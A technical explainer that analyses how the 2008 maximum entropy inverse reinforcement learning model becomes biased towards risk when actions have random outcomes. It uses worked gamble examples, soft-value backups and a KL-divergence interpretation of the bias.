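# Bias of trajectory-level maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning when actions have random outcomes

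## What does maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assume about behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical account of what an agent wants, from the agent's observed behaviour. Maximum entropy IRL is a standard method for this. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents the method alongside a study of how taxi drivers choose their routes. The method assumes that the agent follows a whole course of action with a probability exponential in the reward it brings. This formula has a clean derivation when every action has one certain outcome, but it has to be changed when outcomes are random, and the changed version is biased towards risk.

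Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the inverse problem for control engineering in 1964, and economists have long estimated people's preferences from their choices over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its machine learning form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The approach is appealing partly because demonstrating a task can be much easier than specifying its reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A competent driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb, pedestrians and a preferred lane, but would find it hard to write down the weight of each.

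### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the transition dynamics, which are the probabilities P(s'|s,a) of the next state s' given the current state s and action a. The dynamics are deterministic if each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, and stochastic otherwise. A policy is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A trajectory, written τ, is one full sequence of states and actions, and its return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along it. (Many treatments count later rewards for less. The 2008 algorithm does not.)

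From a fixed starting state, an agent with policy π produces a given trajectory with a probability that is a product over its steps:

P(τ) = ∏ π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a)

The first factor comes from the agent and the second from the environment. When the dynamics are deterministic, the second factor equals 1 at every step of a feasible trajectory, so only the agent's choices remain.

Most of the theory assumes the reward is linear in features. Each state s has a list of measurable properties, f(s), and its reward is the weighted sum θ·f(s), with unknown weights θ. The return of a trajectory τ is then θ·f(τ), where the feature counts f(τ) are the totals of f(s) along the trajectory. If each mile of road has a weight of −1 and each hard left turn has a weight of −0.5, a three-mile route with two hard lefts has a return of −4. IRL has to infer these weights from the observed routes.

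### Why the data do not settle the reward

Many weights fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including that of the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour is on record). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data of the same kind will not help. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change the best policy. But Gleave and Toyer (2022) warn in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other differences matter, because two rewards can be the same in every state the demonstrator visited but differ in states it never entered.

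Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without resolving any of this. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected return is θ·μ, where μ is the policy's expected feature counts. If a learner's policy has expected counts μ₁ and the demonstrator's has μ₂, their expected returns differ by θ·(μ₁ − μ₂), which cannot exceed the length of θ times the distance between μ₁ and μ₂. When the counts match, the learner therefore has the same expected return as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. The argument also holds for stochastic dynamics, since μ is already an average over outcomes. It guarantees only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

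Matching the average also doesn't determine the behaviour. For example, if three routes between the same two points have 0, 1 and 2 scenic stretches, a driver can average 1.575 scenic stretches a trip by taking the third route on 78.75% of trips and the first on the rest, or by taking the third on 57.5% and the second on the rest. Each pattern omits one route entirely, although the average doesn't require either omission.

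### From maximum entropy to the exponential formula

Among the distributions that agree with the data, the principle of maximum entropy selects the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p log p, measures its uncertainty. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely, so the principle assumes as little as possible beyond the data. Gleave and Toyer also mention a justification from game theory. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, predicting with the maximum entropy distribution minimises the largest expected logarithmic loss that the adversary can cause.

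Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle to distributions over whole trajectories. Let f̃ be the demonstrator's average feature counts. The problem is to maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) while keeping Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ p(τ) = 1. A Lagrangian turns the two constraints into extra terms, each with its own multiplier:

L = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + θ·(Σ p(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ(Σ p(τ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to a single p(τ) to zero gives

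−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0, so p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) · exp(λ − 1).

The last factor is the same for every trajectory, and its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1. Writing it as 1/Z gives the formula of the 2008 paper for deterministic dynamics:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ')) over all feasible trajectories τ'.

Z is the partition function, the sum of the unnormalised weights. The reward weights θ first appear as the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraint, and we only later interpret them as what the demonstrator wants.

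This derivation implicitly relies on deterministic dynamics. The maximisation lets p(τ) take any value on any feasible trajectory, and under deterministic dynamics an agent can produce any such distribution by choosing its actions, randomly if necessary. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) gives a more general Lagrangian argument that also weights each trajectory by the probability of its transitions. With a fixed start and deterministic dynamics, that weight is 1 for every feasible trajectory and drops out.

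For the three routes, let each scenic stretch be worth 1, so that the returns are 0, 1 and 2.

| Route | Return | exp(return) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Third | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

Z is 11.11, and the expected number of scenic stretches is 1.575, which matches the driver's average. The entropy is about 0.83, compared with 0.52 and 0.68 for the two patterns that leave out a route.

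### What kind of agent this describes

Under the formula, trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and a trajectory with one more unit of return than another is e (about 2.72) times as likely. The probabilities depend only on differences between returns, so the scale of the reward determines how consistently the driver takes the best route. If the three returns were multiplied by ten, the driver would take the best route more than 99.99% of the time.

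This rules out the all-zero solution. With a zero reward, the model now predicts that every route is equally likely, which is false of any driver with a visible preference. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws the same contrast between maximum entropy models and models of perfectly optimal behaviour. Some ambiguity remains. Suppose each state s is given an arbitrary number h(s), and h(s') − h(s) is added to the reward for each move from s to s'. The additions cancel along a route except at its two ends, and all the routes share those ends, so no probability changes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this problem and the extra assumptions researchers use to deal with it.

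The principle of maximum entropy is about what an observer should conclude, and it does not by itself explain why anyone would behave this way. There are at least two possible explanations. Gleave and Toyer describe a later variant, which coincides with the 2008 model when dynamics are deterministic, as an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising, so that departures from the best action look like random mistakes. Economists derive the same probabilities from an agent that always takes its best option. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, this agent's rewards include passing tastes that the observer cannot see, and if those tastes follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the observer sees exponential choice probabilities. An observer with only choice data cannot tell whether the agent is making mistakes or acting on hidden tastes.

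The assumption predicts different behaviour from earlier probabilistic models, which made the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of the return of the best continuation after it. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The action-based model splits the traffic evenly at the first junction, so the separate path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return trip, the paths branch differently, so the split changes. The maximum entropy model gives each path a third of the traffic in both directions, because it compares whole paths.

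### The soft value

An agent still has to act one step at a time, and the trajectory formula turns into a policy by way of two quantities. The soft action value Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the soft value of the state that follows. The soft value is

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over the actions available in s,

with V = 0 at the destination. This log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum. It lies a little above the best single option, and the excess grows when there are other options nearly as good. The probability of an action is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

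Suppose the first of the three routes splits from the others at the start, s₀, and the second and third split at a later junction. The soft value of that junction is log(e¹ + e²), or 2.31, and the soft value of the start is log(e⁰ + e^2.31), or 2.41. The driver heads for the junction with probability 0.91 and there picks the third route with probability 0.73, which gives the third route an overall probability of 0.67, as in the table. In general, multiplying the action probabilities along a route cancels all the intermediate soft values and leaves exp(R(τ) − V(s₀)). Hence Z = exp V(s₀), as Gleave and Toyer prove. Under deterministic dynamics, choosing among whole trajectories is therefore the same model as choosing action by action.

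### Learning the weights

To fit θ, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is θ·f̃ − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to θ is the model's expected feature counts. The gradient is therefore simple:

observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the demonstrator uses more of a feature than the model predicts, that feature's weight goes up. In the scenic routes example, the demonstrator averages 1.575 scenic stretches per trip. The model predicts 1 at a weight of 0, 1.32 at 0.5 and 1.575 at 1, so the weight rises to 1. Since log Z is convex in θ, any local maximum the search finds is also a global maximum. The feature counts match there, which again guarantees equal performance. An extended abstract with the same title, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, already contains the exponential form and this gradient, and it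 restricts the gradient to problems with "deterministic outcomes".

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with length, so listing them all to get the expected counts is impractical. The 2008 algorithm instead works backwards from the end states, adding up exponentiated rewards to get a partial Z for each state and action. Ratios of these partial Z values give the action probabilities, and a forward pass from the start uses them to add up how often the agent is expected to visit each state.

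### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues first applied the method to a road network, using satellite positioning data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They split the data into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The states were over 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh, and the actions were about 900,000 transitions at intersections. Twenty-two features described each route by the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each type. The model used the same weights for every trip, although each had its own destination. To save time, the researchers compared each driver's path with a smaller class of reasonably good paths rather than with every possible one.

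On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the driver's route, against 77.74% for the best competing model. Rawat and Rust incorrectly report the 78.79% as the share of paths predicted correctly. The model's route matched at least 90% of the distance on 52.98% of trips, and its average log probability for the drivers' paths was −6.85, against −7.91 for the action-based model. Only the log probability is direct evidence about the exponential form, while the other two measures show whether the learned weights make the right route the most likely one.

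*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a much larger successor, also bears on the behavioural assumption. It covers a network of 200 million states and 110 million training routes. In nine test cities, it compared the maximum entropy model with a hybrid that includes all continuations for a limited number of steps and only the best path after that. With the same type of reward function, the hybrid predicted 50.30% of car routes exactly and the maximum entropy model 50.07%. The researchers suggest that people may consider many routes up to some horizon and approximate beyond it. This is plausible, but a difference of 0.23 percentage points is weak evidence for it.

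Both studies model the road network as deterministic, so a driver who chooses a turn always ends up on the chosen road. This is reasonable for streets, and it means that the derivation applies to the taxi study. However, the 2008 results therefore did not test the method on random outcomes, although the same paper offers a formula for them.

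## What did the 2008 paper do when actions have random outcomes?

The 2008 paper deals with random outcomes in a short passage headed "Non-Deterministic Path Distributions". The deterministic formula no longer applies directly, since an agent can't make a coin land heads more often because heads has a higher reward. Ziebart and colleagues first rewrote the random problem as a collection of deterministic ones, which gave an expression that takes too much computation to evaluate (their Equation 3). They then simplified it to a formula that is easy to compute (Equation 4) by making an assumption that can be badly wrong.

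### Equation 3: fix the outcomes, then average

Imagine that before the agent starts, chance settles the outcome of every action the agent could take in every state. Let o stand for one complete draw of this kind, and P(o) for its probability. Given o, each action leads to one definite next state, so the deterministic formula applies. The feasible trajectories are those that agree with o at every step, and together they have their own partition function, Z(o). Averaging over all the draws gives Equation 3:

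P(τ) = Σ P(o) · exp(R(τ)) / Z(o), summed over the draws o that agree with τ.

This is the outcome-mixture model, a mixture of deterministic models with one for each draw.

The paper describes a draw as "specifying the next state for every action", but doesn't say whether repeating an action in the same state can give a different outcome. Suppose an agent pushes a sticky door, fails, and pushes again. If a draw held only one outcome for pushing that door, the second push would fail too, and a trajectory with a failure followed by a success would have probability zero. The draw therefore needs a separate outcome for each time step. The later move to Equation 4 also depends on having these separate outcomes.

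Equation 3 is impractical because there are too many draws. Twenty random actions with two outcomes each give more than a million draws, and each draw has its own partition function.

### The gamble example

A single choice is enough to show what the formula predicts. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble that pays +2 or −4 with equal chance. The gamble's expected value is −1, so an agent that cares about its average return and has to choose before the coin lands does better to play safe. (The example is a smaller relative of RiskyPath, a problem that Gleave and Toyer adapted from Ziebart's thesis, in which an agent can take a sure route to a goal or a shortcut that may end badly.)

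There are two draws, each with probability 0.5. In the winning draw, the feasible trajectories have returns of 0 and 2, so

Z(win) = e⁰ + e² = 8.39, and the probability of gambling is 7.39/8.39 = 0.88.

In the losing draw, the returns are 0 and −4, so

Z(lose) = e⁰ + e⁻⁴ = 1.02, and the probability of gambling is 0.018/1.02 = 0.018.

The average of the two gambling probabilities is 0.45.

That figure comes from an agent that gambles 88% of the time when the coin is going to favour it and about 2% of the time when it isn't, because each term of Equation 3 describes an agent that knows the outcome beforehand. The gambles it takes therefore win 98% of the time, although the coin is fair. This is easy to miss because the figure looks reasonable for a slightly erratic agent facing a poor bet.

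Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey make essentially this criticism of their earlier work in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). They describe the 2008 proposal as a model that sums over future states, and object that such models treat future information as available from the start. An agent in a random environment learns what state it has reached only after it acts, so that state can't have influenced the action.

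Equation 3 at least keeps the odds of the draws fixed. The winning draw comes up half the time, so the total probability of winning can't exceed 0.5, however large the prize. Equation 4 removes this limit, but under Equation 3 even an enormous prize would raise the predicted probability of gambling only to about 0.51, with 0.5 coming from the winning draw and about 0.01 from the losing one.

### From Equation 3 to Equation 4

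Ziebart and colleagues make two assumptions to get a tractable formula. One is that the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour, and the other is that the partition function is the same for every draw. If Z(o) always equals some constant Z, it comes out of the sum along with exp(R(τ)), which doesn't depend on the draw:

P(τ) = (exp(R(τ)) / Z) · Σ P(o), summed over the draws o that agree with τ.

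The remaining sum is the probability that a random draw agrees with τ at every step. The outcomes at different steps are independent given the states and actions, so this probability is the product of the transition probabilities along τ. The result is Equation 4:

P(τ) = (exp(R(τ)) / Z) · ∏ P(s'|s,a)

This is the trajectory model. It multiplies each trajectory's weight in the deterministic formula by the probability of the trajectory's chance events. That probability is 1 when nothing is random, so the model looks like a natural generalisation.

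For the gamble, the three trajectories have these weights:

| Trajectory | Transition probability | exp(return) | Weight | Probability under Equation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.213 |
| Gamble and win | 0.5 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.785 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

The weights add up to 4.70. The agent now gambles with probability 0.79, up from 0.45, and wins 99.75% of those gambles. Its total probability of winning is also about 0.79, which no real agent could achieve, because even one that always gambled would win only half the time.

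The algebra is correct, so the error comes from the assumption about Z. The two partition functions are 8.39 and 1.02, but Equation 4 replaces both with their average, 4.70. Multiplying and dividing each term of Equation 4 by Z(o) gives a mixture like Equation 3, but with each draw's probability changed from P(o) to P(o) · Z(o)/Z. The winning draw's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and the losing draw's falls to 0.11. Averaging the earlier gambling probabilities of 0.88 and 0.018 with these new weights gives 0.79 again. Equation 4 therefore keeps the foresight of Equation 3 and also makes lucky draws more likely.

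This algebra doesn't use the assumption that chance has a limited effect on behaviour, and that assumption can't replace the assumption of a constant Z. Suppose the safe action didn't exist and the agent had to gamble. Chance would then have no effect on its behaviour, but the partition functions would still be 7.39 and 0.018. Equation 4 would still predict a win 99.75% of the time, whereas Equation 3 would correctly give 50%. The paper gives no bound on the error when either assumption holds only approximately.

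The paper does say openly that Equation 4 is an approximation. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, repeat that the 2008 treatment was "an approximate approach" and offer a replacement that they call exact. In it, the average over next states moves inside the exponential:

Z(s) = Σ exp(θ·f(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) · Z(s')), with the outer sum over actions and the inner sum over next states.

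As printed, this can't be right, because it doesn't reduce to the exponential formula when outcomes are certain. It does if we replace Z(s') with log Z(s'), as in the 2010 paper.

Later sources have not all repeated the caveat. Maximilian Luz (2019), in slides that accompany an open-source implementation of the 2008 method, lists limited transition randomness among the method's assumptions and notes that the adaptation biases the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still uses Equation 4 for stochastic environments. It weights the trajectory distribution by transition probabilities and fits the reward weights by maximising the likelihood of the data under that distribution.

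### How Algorithm 1 computes the policy

Ziebart and colleagues turn Equation 4 into a policy in their Equation 5 by making each action's probability proportional to the total probability of all trajectories that begin with it. The backward pass of their Algorithm 1 computes these action probabilities.

The algorithm counts a state's reward when the agent leaves that state. The model of the gamble therefore needs a start state worth 0, "safe", "win" and "lose" states worth 0, 2 and −4, and an end state that follows those three. Without the end state, the algorithm would stop at "win" and "lose" before counting their rewards, and it would give the gamble a probability of exactly 0.5.

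The backward pass begins by setting Z = 1 at the end state. It then works towards the start with two rules:

Z(s,a) = exp(reward of s) · Σ P(s'|s,a) · Z(s'), summed over next states, and

Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a), summed over actions.

The first round gives Z = 1 for "safe", 7.39 for "win" and 0.018 for "lose". At the start state, the safe action gets a value of 1 and the gamble gets 3.70, the average of 7.39 and 0.018. Averaging exponentiated returns causes the high gambling probability. The values of the two actions add up to 4.70, the same partition function as before.

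The next step divides each action's value by the total for its state. The gamble gets 3.70/4.70, or 0.79. So far Algorithm 1 agrees exactly with Equation 4.

The forward pass puts the agent in the start state with probability 1 and moves that probability forward, one time step after another:

D(s', t+1) = Σ D(s,t) · P(a|s) · P(s'|s,a), summed over current states and actions.

D(s,t) is the probability of being in state s at time t. Summing D over time gives the expected number of visits to each state. The 2008 paper prints this step with the two state indices swapped, so probability appears to flow from the next state to the current one. Luz's slides have them in the right order.

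### The forward pass leaves Equation 4 behind

The forward pass uses the true transition probabilities. In the gamble example, the agent gambles with probability 0.79 and the two outcomes are equally likely, so it reaches "win" and "lose" with probability 0.39 each. Under Equation 4, the probabilities are 0.79 for "win" and 0.002 for "lose".

| | Equation 3 | Equation 4 | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
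| Plays safe | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gambles and wins | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Gambles and loses | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.39 |
| Expected return | 0.84 | 1.56 | −0.79 |

Algorithm 1 takes its policy from Equation 4 but runs it in the real environment, where half the gambles lose. This gives an expected return with the opposite sign from the one under Equation 4. To get the visit frequencies that Equation 4 implies, the forward pass would have to multiply each transition probability by the next state's Z and rescale the results to sum to 1. For the gamble, this would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 99.75%.

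The discrepancy affects learning because the visit frequencies are used to compute the gradient. The 2008 paper writes the gradient in two forms and treats them as equal. Both start with the observed feature counts. The first form subtracts the counts expected under the trajectory distribution, and the second subtracts the counts computed from the visit frequencies. The two forms are equal when outcomes are certain, but they generally differ when outcomes are random, a case the paper's notation also covers.

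The first form is the true gradient of Equation 4's likelihood. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so the average log-likelihood is still θ·f̃ − log Z plus a constant, and log Z is still convex. The second form, which Algorithm 1 computes, can differ from the true gradient. Suppose "win" and "lose" each have their own feature and weight, the current weights are 2 and −4, and the demonstrator gambles on a fair coin 79% of the time. The observed frequencies of "win" and "lose" are then both 0.39. Algorithm 1 computes the same frequencies from the current weights, so it doesn't change them. The true gradient is −0.39 for the "win" weight and +0.39 for the "lose" weight, so following it would move the two weights closer together.

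In this example, Algorithm 1's update isn't the gradient of any function. If it were, changing the "lose" weight would affect the update's "win" component exactly as much as changing the "win" weight affects its "lose" component. At the current weights, the second effect is about 400 times the first. The convexity argument from the deterministic case therefore doesn't guarantee that the search converges to the best weights.

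One advantage of using the true probabilities is that if Algorithm 1 matches the feature counts, its policy would achieve those counts in practice, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal expected return still applies. Following the true gradient makes the counts match only under Equation 4, and the resulting policy may not achieve them when outcomes follow the true probabilities.

In a footnote to the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues suggest a further refinement for random environments. A small set of demonstrations reflects luck as well as the agent's choices. For example, an agent that gambled ten times might have won seven. They propose fitting the model to the observed counts, running the resulting policy in the environment to get better estimates of those counts, and then fitting again. They mention that the likelihood is not convex, and they omit the full derivation for lack of space.

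Snoswell and colleagues later reviewed the existing algorithms and implementations. They describe the gradients from this forward pass as approximate and report that Ziebart confirmed this. Two programs that implement "the 2008 method" can therefore learn different rewards from the same demonstrations if one maximises the likelihood of Equation 4 and the other follows Algorithm 1 as printed.

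## Why does the model behave as if the agent chose its luck?

Algorithm 1 makes the gamble attractive by averaging exponentiated returns. Taking logarithms of its backward pass shows what this does at a single step. Write Q(s,a) for log Z(s,a), V(s) for log Z(s) and r for the reward of the current state. The rule for actions becomes

Q(s,a) = r + log Σ P(s'|s,a) · exp V(s'), summed over next states,

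or r + log E[exp V(s')] for short, where E is the average over next states under the true transition probabilities. The rule for states becomes V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), the same soft value as in the deterministic case. Researchers call a rule of this kind a backup, because it carries values from later states back to earlier ones.

An agent that cares about its average return needs a different backup:

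Q(s,a) = r + E[V(s')]

When an action has only one possible outcome, the logarithm undoes the exponential and the two backups give the same value. For the gamble, they differ. V is 2 after a win and −4 after a loss, so the ordinary average is −1, while log E[exp V] is log 3.70, or 1.31. The safe action is worth 0, so the gamble looks worse than the safe action under the ordinary average but better under log E[exp V].

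The loss hardly counts because its exponential is so small. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that one very good outcome can dominate this backup even when other likely outcomes are terrible. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) isolates the effect in a problem with a single choice and random rewards, so it doesn't require a long chain of decisions. The effect depends only on whether we average before or after exponentiating. The gamble's weight is 0.37 if we exponentiate its average return, but 3.70 if we average its exponentiated returns.

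### Reasoning backwards from success

Levine reaches the same backup by treating decision-making as inference. We lower all the rewards enough that none is positive, and add a signal at each step that equals "success" with probability exp(r). We then infer what the agent probably did, given success at every step. If all actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the distribution in Equation 4.

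To apply this to the gamble, we subtract 2 from every return. A win then counts as a success with probability 1, playing safe with probability 0.135 and a loss with probability 0.0025. If 1,000 agents play safe and 1,000 gamble, about 135 of the safe players succeed, along with all 500 winners and about one of the 500 losers. Gamblers make up 79% of the successes, and nearly all of those gamblers won.

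If we know that things went well, it is reasonable to suspect that the agent gambled and got lucky. That inference is correct in hindsight, but the model wrongly uses it to describe how agents choose before they know the outcome. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in planning methods that condition on reaching a goal. These methods favour trajectories that reach the goal through luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also attributes this optimism to exact inference in this kind of model and calls it an artifact.

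### Paying for an outcome

Since P · exp V equals exp(V + log P), we can also write the backup as

Q(s,a) = r + log Σ exp(V(s') + log P(s'|s,a)), summed over next states.

This has the same log-sum-exp form as the soft value, but it sums over next states, whereas the soft value sums over actions, which the agent can choose. It also adds log P, which is zero or negative, to each state's value. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues call the implication "disconcerting": the agent picks its next state and takes a penalty of log P to ignore the real randomness. They give this as the reason a model with this backup predicted actions less well than their new model.

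The model subtracts log 2, or 0.69, from the reward for each outcome of a fair coin flip. This gives a win a net score of 1.31 and a loss −4.69, while playing safe scores 0. Equation 4 weights each option by the exponential of its score, so the modelled agent chooses among the three as if each were certain.

The penalty depends only on how unlikely the outcome is, not on how much is at stake. A one-in-a-million event has a penalty of 13.8. Consider a lottery ticket that gives a reward of 20 with that probability and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is 0.00002, barely better than a safe 0. But winning is still worth 6.2 after the penalty, so Equation 4 gives the jackpot a probability of 99.6%. Gleave and Toyer point out that no policy an agent could follow can beat the true odds, which here are one in a million. The model does rule out impossible outcomes, because their penalty is infinite.

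The log-probabilities of the transitions add up over a trajectory, so the model scores the trajectory by R(τ) + Σ log P(s'|s,a) instead of R(τ). Luz's slides present this sum as the method's biased reward, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists the extra term as one of the main theoretical drawbacks of maximum entropy IRL.

### Tilted dynamics

The modelled agent also has a cheaper option than buying one outcome for certain, which is to shift the odds. Under Equation 4, once the agent has chosen an action, the next state has probability

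P̃(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,a) · exp V(s') / E[exp V(s')]

These tilted dynamics, which Algorithm 1's forward pass leaves out, favour high-value states. If we multiply the action probabilities exp(Q − V) by the tilted transition probabilities along a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel and leave Equation 4. Equation 4 therefore describes an agent that acts one step at a time in a world where random outcomes are biased in its favour. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that a similar tilt appears when the dynamics are left free to vary in active inference, a framework from neuroscience that treats action as a form of inference.

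The price of shifting the odds is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the true distribution over next states is P and the agent replaces it with W, the divergence is

KL(W‖P) = Σ W(s') · log(W(s')/P(s'))

It is zero if W and P are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if W allows something that P rules out. The backup contains the best deal available at this price:

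log E_P[exp V] = max over W of { E_W[V] − KL(W‖P) }

To see why, take the logarithm of the formula for P̃ and substitute it into the definition of the divergence. For every W, this gives

E_W[V] − KL(W‖P) = log E_P[exp V] − KL(W‖P̃)

The last divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only when W is P̃. The tilted dynamics are therefore the best purchase. For the gamble, the possible purchases include these:

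| Chance of winning | Average return | Price | Return minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the real coin) | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 1.70 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| 99.75% (tilted dynamics) | 1.99 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

(The last two rows differ in the third decimal place, 1.309 against 1.307.) Small changes in the odds carry a very small penalty. Going from 50% to 75% adds a penalty of 0.13 and raises the average return by 1.5, enough to make the gamble better than playing safe. Levine describes the agent similarly, as having control over the dynamics and a penalty for departing from them. An agent with even a little of this control would sensibly use it to prevent rare disasters.

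The identity also holds for whole trajectories. Let p₀ be a distribution that weights each trajectory only by its transition probabilities. Equation 4 is then the distribution p that maximises the average return minus KL(p‖p₀). Snoswell and colleagues call the original 2008 argument for random outcomes heuristic. They derive the same formula properly with a Lagrangian argument, but the formula is still just as optimistic.

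It also explains a gap in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, where Ziebart and colleagues derive their replacement formula by maximising entropy relative to p₀. If any distribution over trajectories is allowed, this gives Equation 4 again. To get a formula like theirs, the dynamics must also be held fixed.

### How large is the error?

The error in one backup is log E[exp V] − E[V], the amount by which the backup exceeds the ordinary average. By Jensen's inequality, the average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so this error is never negative. This also follows from the table, because the agent can always leave the odds unchanged without penalty, so its best choice of odds does at least as well as the ordinary average.

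The error is zero only when all the possible next states have the same value. When their values are close together, the error is about half the variance of V(s'), because

log E[exp V] = E[V] + ½ Var(V) + smaller terms.

If two actions have the same average value, the modelled agent therefore prefers the one whose outcomes vary more, at least when the variation is small. Hoeffding's lemma limits the error to one eighth of the squared range of V(s'). For example, if the best and worst next states differ in value by 0.4, the backup is off by at most 0.02.

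These figures are less informative for large stakes. In the gamble, half the variance and Hoeffding's limit are both 4.5, but the error is only 2.31. A tighter limit is the best value of V minus the average, which is 3 here, because log E[exp V] can't exceed the best value. As the stakes rise, the error at first grows with their square and later only in proportion to them.

The optimism described so far comes from a single backup. In a longer task, V(s') already includes the optimism from later steps, and the current step's backup adds more.

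The backup's error is zero when a coin decides between two equally good states, so the backup doesn't reward randomness itself. Gleave and Toyer warn about a different bias, which arises when an agent can't change the odds but gets a bonus for the ordinary entropy of its trajectories. That bonus includes the randomness of the environment, so the coin adds 0.69 whichever states it leads to. The gamble would then be worth −0.31, which is too high but still worse than playing safe. The trajectory model values the gamble at 1.31 because it lets the agent change the coin's odds.

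### Larger rewards make it worse

The size of the error depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiply every reward in the gamble by k, and define the gamble's certainty equivalent as the sure payment, in the original units, that the model values equally:

(1/k) · log E[exp(kR)]

| k | Certainty equivalent | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.56 | 0.49 |
| 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.79 |
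| 5 | 1.86 | 0.9999 |

As k approaches zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the true average of −1. As k grows, it approaches 2, the best outcome. The model ranks the gamble above the alternative once k exceeds about 0.24, the positive solution of e²ᵏ + e⁻⁴ᵏ = 2. Even at k = 0.1, the certainty equivalent is well above −1, and the error in the scaled rewards is 0.044, almost exactly half their variance.

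In the deterministic model, a larger reward scale only makes the agent more consistent. Levine writes that ordinary optimal control reappears in the limit of infinitely large rewards, which is true when outcomes are certain or the method holds the dynamics fixed. With the log-expected-exponential backup, the agent in this limit picks the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Raising the reward scale k from 1 to 5 should make an agent less likely to take a bad bet. With the ordinary average, the probability of gambling falls from 0.27 to 0.007, but in the trajectory model it rises to nearly 1. A demonstrator who makes good decisions more reliably has to be described with a larger scale, which makes the model exaggerate the value of a gamble more.

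*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* writes the same backup with a temperature equal to 1/k. The formula for the certainty equivalent is also known as the entropic risk measure, and with a positive k it describes a taste for risk. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately uses it to make learning agents optimistic, averaging over actions instead of next states. The designer can choose k there to set the degree of optimism. In the 2008 model, k has to represent both how consistent the demonstrator is and how much the demonstrator likes risk.

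### Penalties stop working

Increasing the penalty for losing barely reduces the probability that the modelled agent gambles. Even if we drop the losing outcome from the sum, as if its penalty were infinite, the win alone gives the gamble a weight of 3.69 against 1 for playing safe, so the probability of gambling can't fall below 3.69/4.69, or about 0.787. Raising the penalty from 4 to infinity lowers the probability only from 0.7874 to 0.7870. With a penalty of a million, the gamble loses about half a million on average, and the modelled agent still takes it 79% of the time.

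This insensitivity comes from the tilted dynamics. When V(s') changes by a small amount, the action's value changes by that amount times the tilted probability of s'. Adding 0.1 to the prize raises the gamble's value by almost 0.1, while adding 0.1 to the penalty lowers it by 0.00025. A larger penalty also lowers the tilted probability of losing, so each further increase has even less effect.

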